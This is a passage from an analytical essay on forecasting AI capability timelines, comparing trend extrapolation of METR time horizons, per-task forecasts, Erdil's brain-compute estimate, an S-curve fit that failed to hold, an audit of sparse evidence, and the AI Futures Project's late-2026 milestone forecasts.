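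People may still have been right more often than not, because the scoring penalizes overconfidence heavily. Someone who is 90% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.98, which is worse than the penalty for answering 50% every time. The players were also self-selected, and the test may have been harder than a random sample of everyday requests because Carlini was interested in tasks that revealed surprising strengths and weaknesses.

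Still, the players misjudged how much an existing model's ability varied between tasks, even though they didn't need to predict any progress. That should make us wary of anyone who is very sure which tasks the next model will manage.

### Three ways to make a forecast

A forecaster can take a single measure, such as the ECI or METR's time horizon, and extrapolate its trend. The best argument for this method is its record. It predicted the date of the first computer chess champion to within a few years, and Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that crude extrapolation had beaten experts in a long study of political forecasts. Extrapolation also leaves less room for wishful thinking, because the trend determines the forecast.

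The typical mistake in extrapolating a trend line is to assume that it still measures what people want to know. Extrapolation also requires a threshold, and nobody knows which time horizon or index score corresponds to, say, replacing a programmer.

Forecasting each task and combining the answers allows for AI being better at some tasks than others. A forecaster could say that AI will do a company's bookkeeping long before its plumbing, and the people who know each job best can supply the dates. Levermore's shuffling test suggests that such forecasts contain some real information about the order in which AI will become able to do different tasks.

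Forecasts across many tasks typically go wrong by treating the tasks as separate, when one new technique can bring many of them forward at once. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had no reason to expect that models trained to predict text would also do well at essays, code and competition maths. When they did, the forecasts for all three were too late, so averaging them didn't cancel the errors.

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation often works for tasks AI can already do to some degree, but fails for tasks it can't do at all. If every model scores near zero, there is no trend to extend. In 2016, the researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions, which were among AI's most important abilities by 2025.

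Erdil instead starts from the human brain, which performs very roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about $10^9$ seconds, so $10^{24}$ operations of learning must be enough to produce an adult mind. Developers already have that much computing power and, for most tasks, as much data as a person sees, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's.

To estimate when they might find one, Erdil assumes that the search will take somewhere between the computing power already used, perhaps $10^{26}$ to $10^{30}$ operations, and $10^{45}$, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. Each power of ten in that range is equally likely. If total computing rises a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, for a chance of

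$$\frac{3}{45-30} = 20\% \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{3}{45-26} \approx 16\%$$

Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

The approach explains the pattern of misses in the 2016 survey fairly well. Evolution has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but has had almost no time to refine algebra, so it should be easier to build machines that match us in the Putnam mathematics competition than at doing laundry. But Erdil wrote after much of this had become clear, so it isn't a successful prediction.

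The usual problem with this kind of reasoning is that a guess can determine the answer. With an upper limit of $10^{39}$ instead of $10^{45}$, the first fraction above would be 33%. No experiment could currently show which limit is better, and the forecaster may get very little feedback before the date arrives.

Extending the trend is hard to beat for forecasting the next year or two of progress on a benchmark that models have partly solved. For work at which AI still fails completely, the other two methods are almost the only options, and the dates they produce should have wide margins of error.

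### Does the trend level off?

Extending a line also requires choosing its shape. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's time-horizon data fit a curve that levels off. They used 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and fitted an S-shaped curve,

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $d$ is the model's release date. Such a curve steepens until its inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling of $\gamma$. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which was already in the past.

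The curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, when the best models had horizons of a little under two hours, so the ceiling must have been between three and four hours. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released just after the last model in the data used to fit the curve, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. By November 2026, METR's figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

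Ge and colleagues also proposed a version in which a model's horizon is its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Each part follows its own S-curve. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The resulting curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

The months since July are therefore a fairer test, and the flattening hasn't appeared. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November, METR still estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months.

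Ge and colleagues acknowledged that a new breakthrough could keep growth going. That is reasonable, but it makes the idea difficult to test unless someone says beforehand what would count as a breakthrough. They also said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to replace it. They had a point, because several curves can fit the same 15 models and then diverge.

Ge and colleagues also used a measure of fit that favoured the S-curve. It squared the errors in minutes, so a ten-minute error on a 160-minute horizon counted a hundred times as much as a one-minute error on GPT-2's two-second horizon, even though the second estimate was off by a factor of about 30. METR avoids this by fitting the logarithms of the horizons, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the difference makes the comparison unfair.

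### How much evidence there is

Forecasters who use different methods often rely on the same few numbers. Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public records but ended up auditing the records. The audit, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026.

Predicting time horizons from the computing power used in training requires systems with both figures, and Costa found only seven. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, had no estimate of training compute. All 35 open systems had an estimate, but none had a time horizon from METR.

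The audit also counted 71 quantitative results, 52 of them (73%) from METR's time-horizon programme. Any bias in METR's tasks would therefore affect most of this evidence. However, the 52 results seem to be the 50% and 80% horizons of 26 systems, and METR calculates both horizons from the same test runs. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to about 58%.

Links between versions of a test were also weak. Seven systems had results on both the old and new versions of METR's tests, and each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling time of four months on the old version would therefore become 3.3 months on the new one without any change in the models. With only seven shared systems, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of around 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference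 would take about 31 shared systems.

Costa chose the 62 systems for a particular analysis and says they are not a census, so the percentages describe only that collection. The audit leaves out some known models, and including more results from other testers would have lowered METR's share. The shortage of systems with both kinds of data is less likely to be a result of Costa's selection, because companies have largely stopped publishing how much computing power they use.

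### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, explains its forecasts more fully than most forecasters do, so its work is useful for seeing how much the choice of measure matters. It has also changed its dates often. At the end of 2025, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast to "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he then moved his date for an *automated coder*, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August he had moved it to November 2027.

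The group originally based this forecast on METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say this method has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would reach a working month around September 2027 and a working year around October 2028, so the forecast date would be 13 months later if the required horizon were a year rather than a month.

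They therefore added two more measures, AI company revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In a simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20:

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21\text{ months}$$

That gives May 2028. But estimates of the current uplift varied widely. With everything else the same, an uplift of 1.2, the top of METR's measured range, would give May 2029, while an uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff, would give September 2027.

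To the authors' surprise, all three measures led to similar dates in their full model. The authors' own median dates differed more, at November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. They disagreed even more about how late it could be. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030, while Eli Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. At least within this group, judgements about how the model should work affected the dates more than the choice of measure did.

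In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group turned to a harder milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, tried several methods:

| What they extended | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, matched to METR's estimate of AI's contribution | February 2027 |
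| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Coding uplift for each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The choice of method moves the date by less than a year and a half. But much of the data describes one company, Anthropic, so several rows would be wrong in the same direction if its progress in 2026 was unusual. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much by November as METR's report implied.

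Other disagreements arise partly because forecasters are often predicting different milestones, as Zvi warns in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. For example, an AI could replace a lab's researchers well before it could do every office job. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Different milestones can't explain the widest gap, however. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks. The expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, even though its definition requires AI to beat only 90% of professionals. The panel answered in spring, before METR's report, and was predicting when its members would *agree* that such AI existed, which could make its date somewhat later. But a gap of more than twenty years suggests a deeper disagreement about whether fast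 progress on research and coding will soon carry over to everything else.
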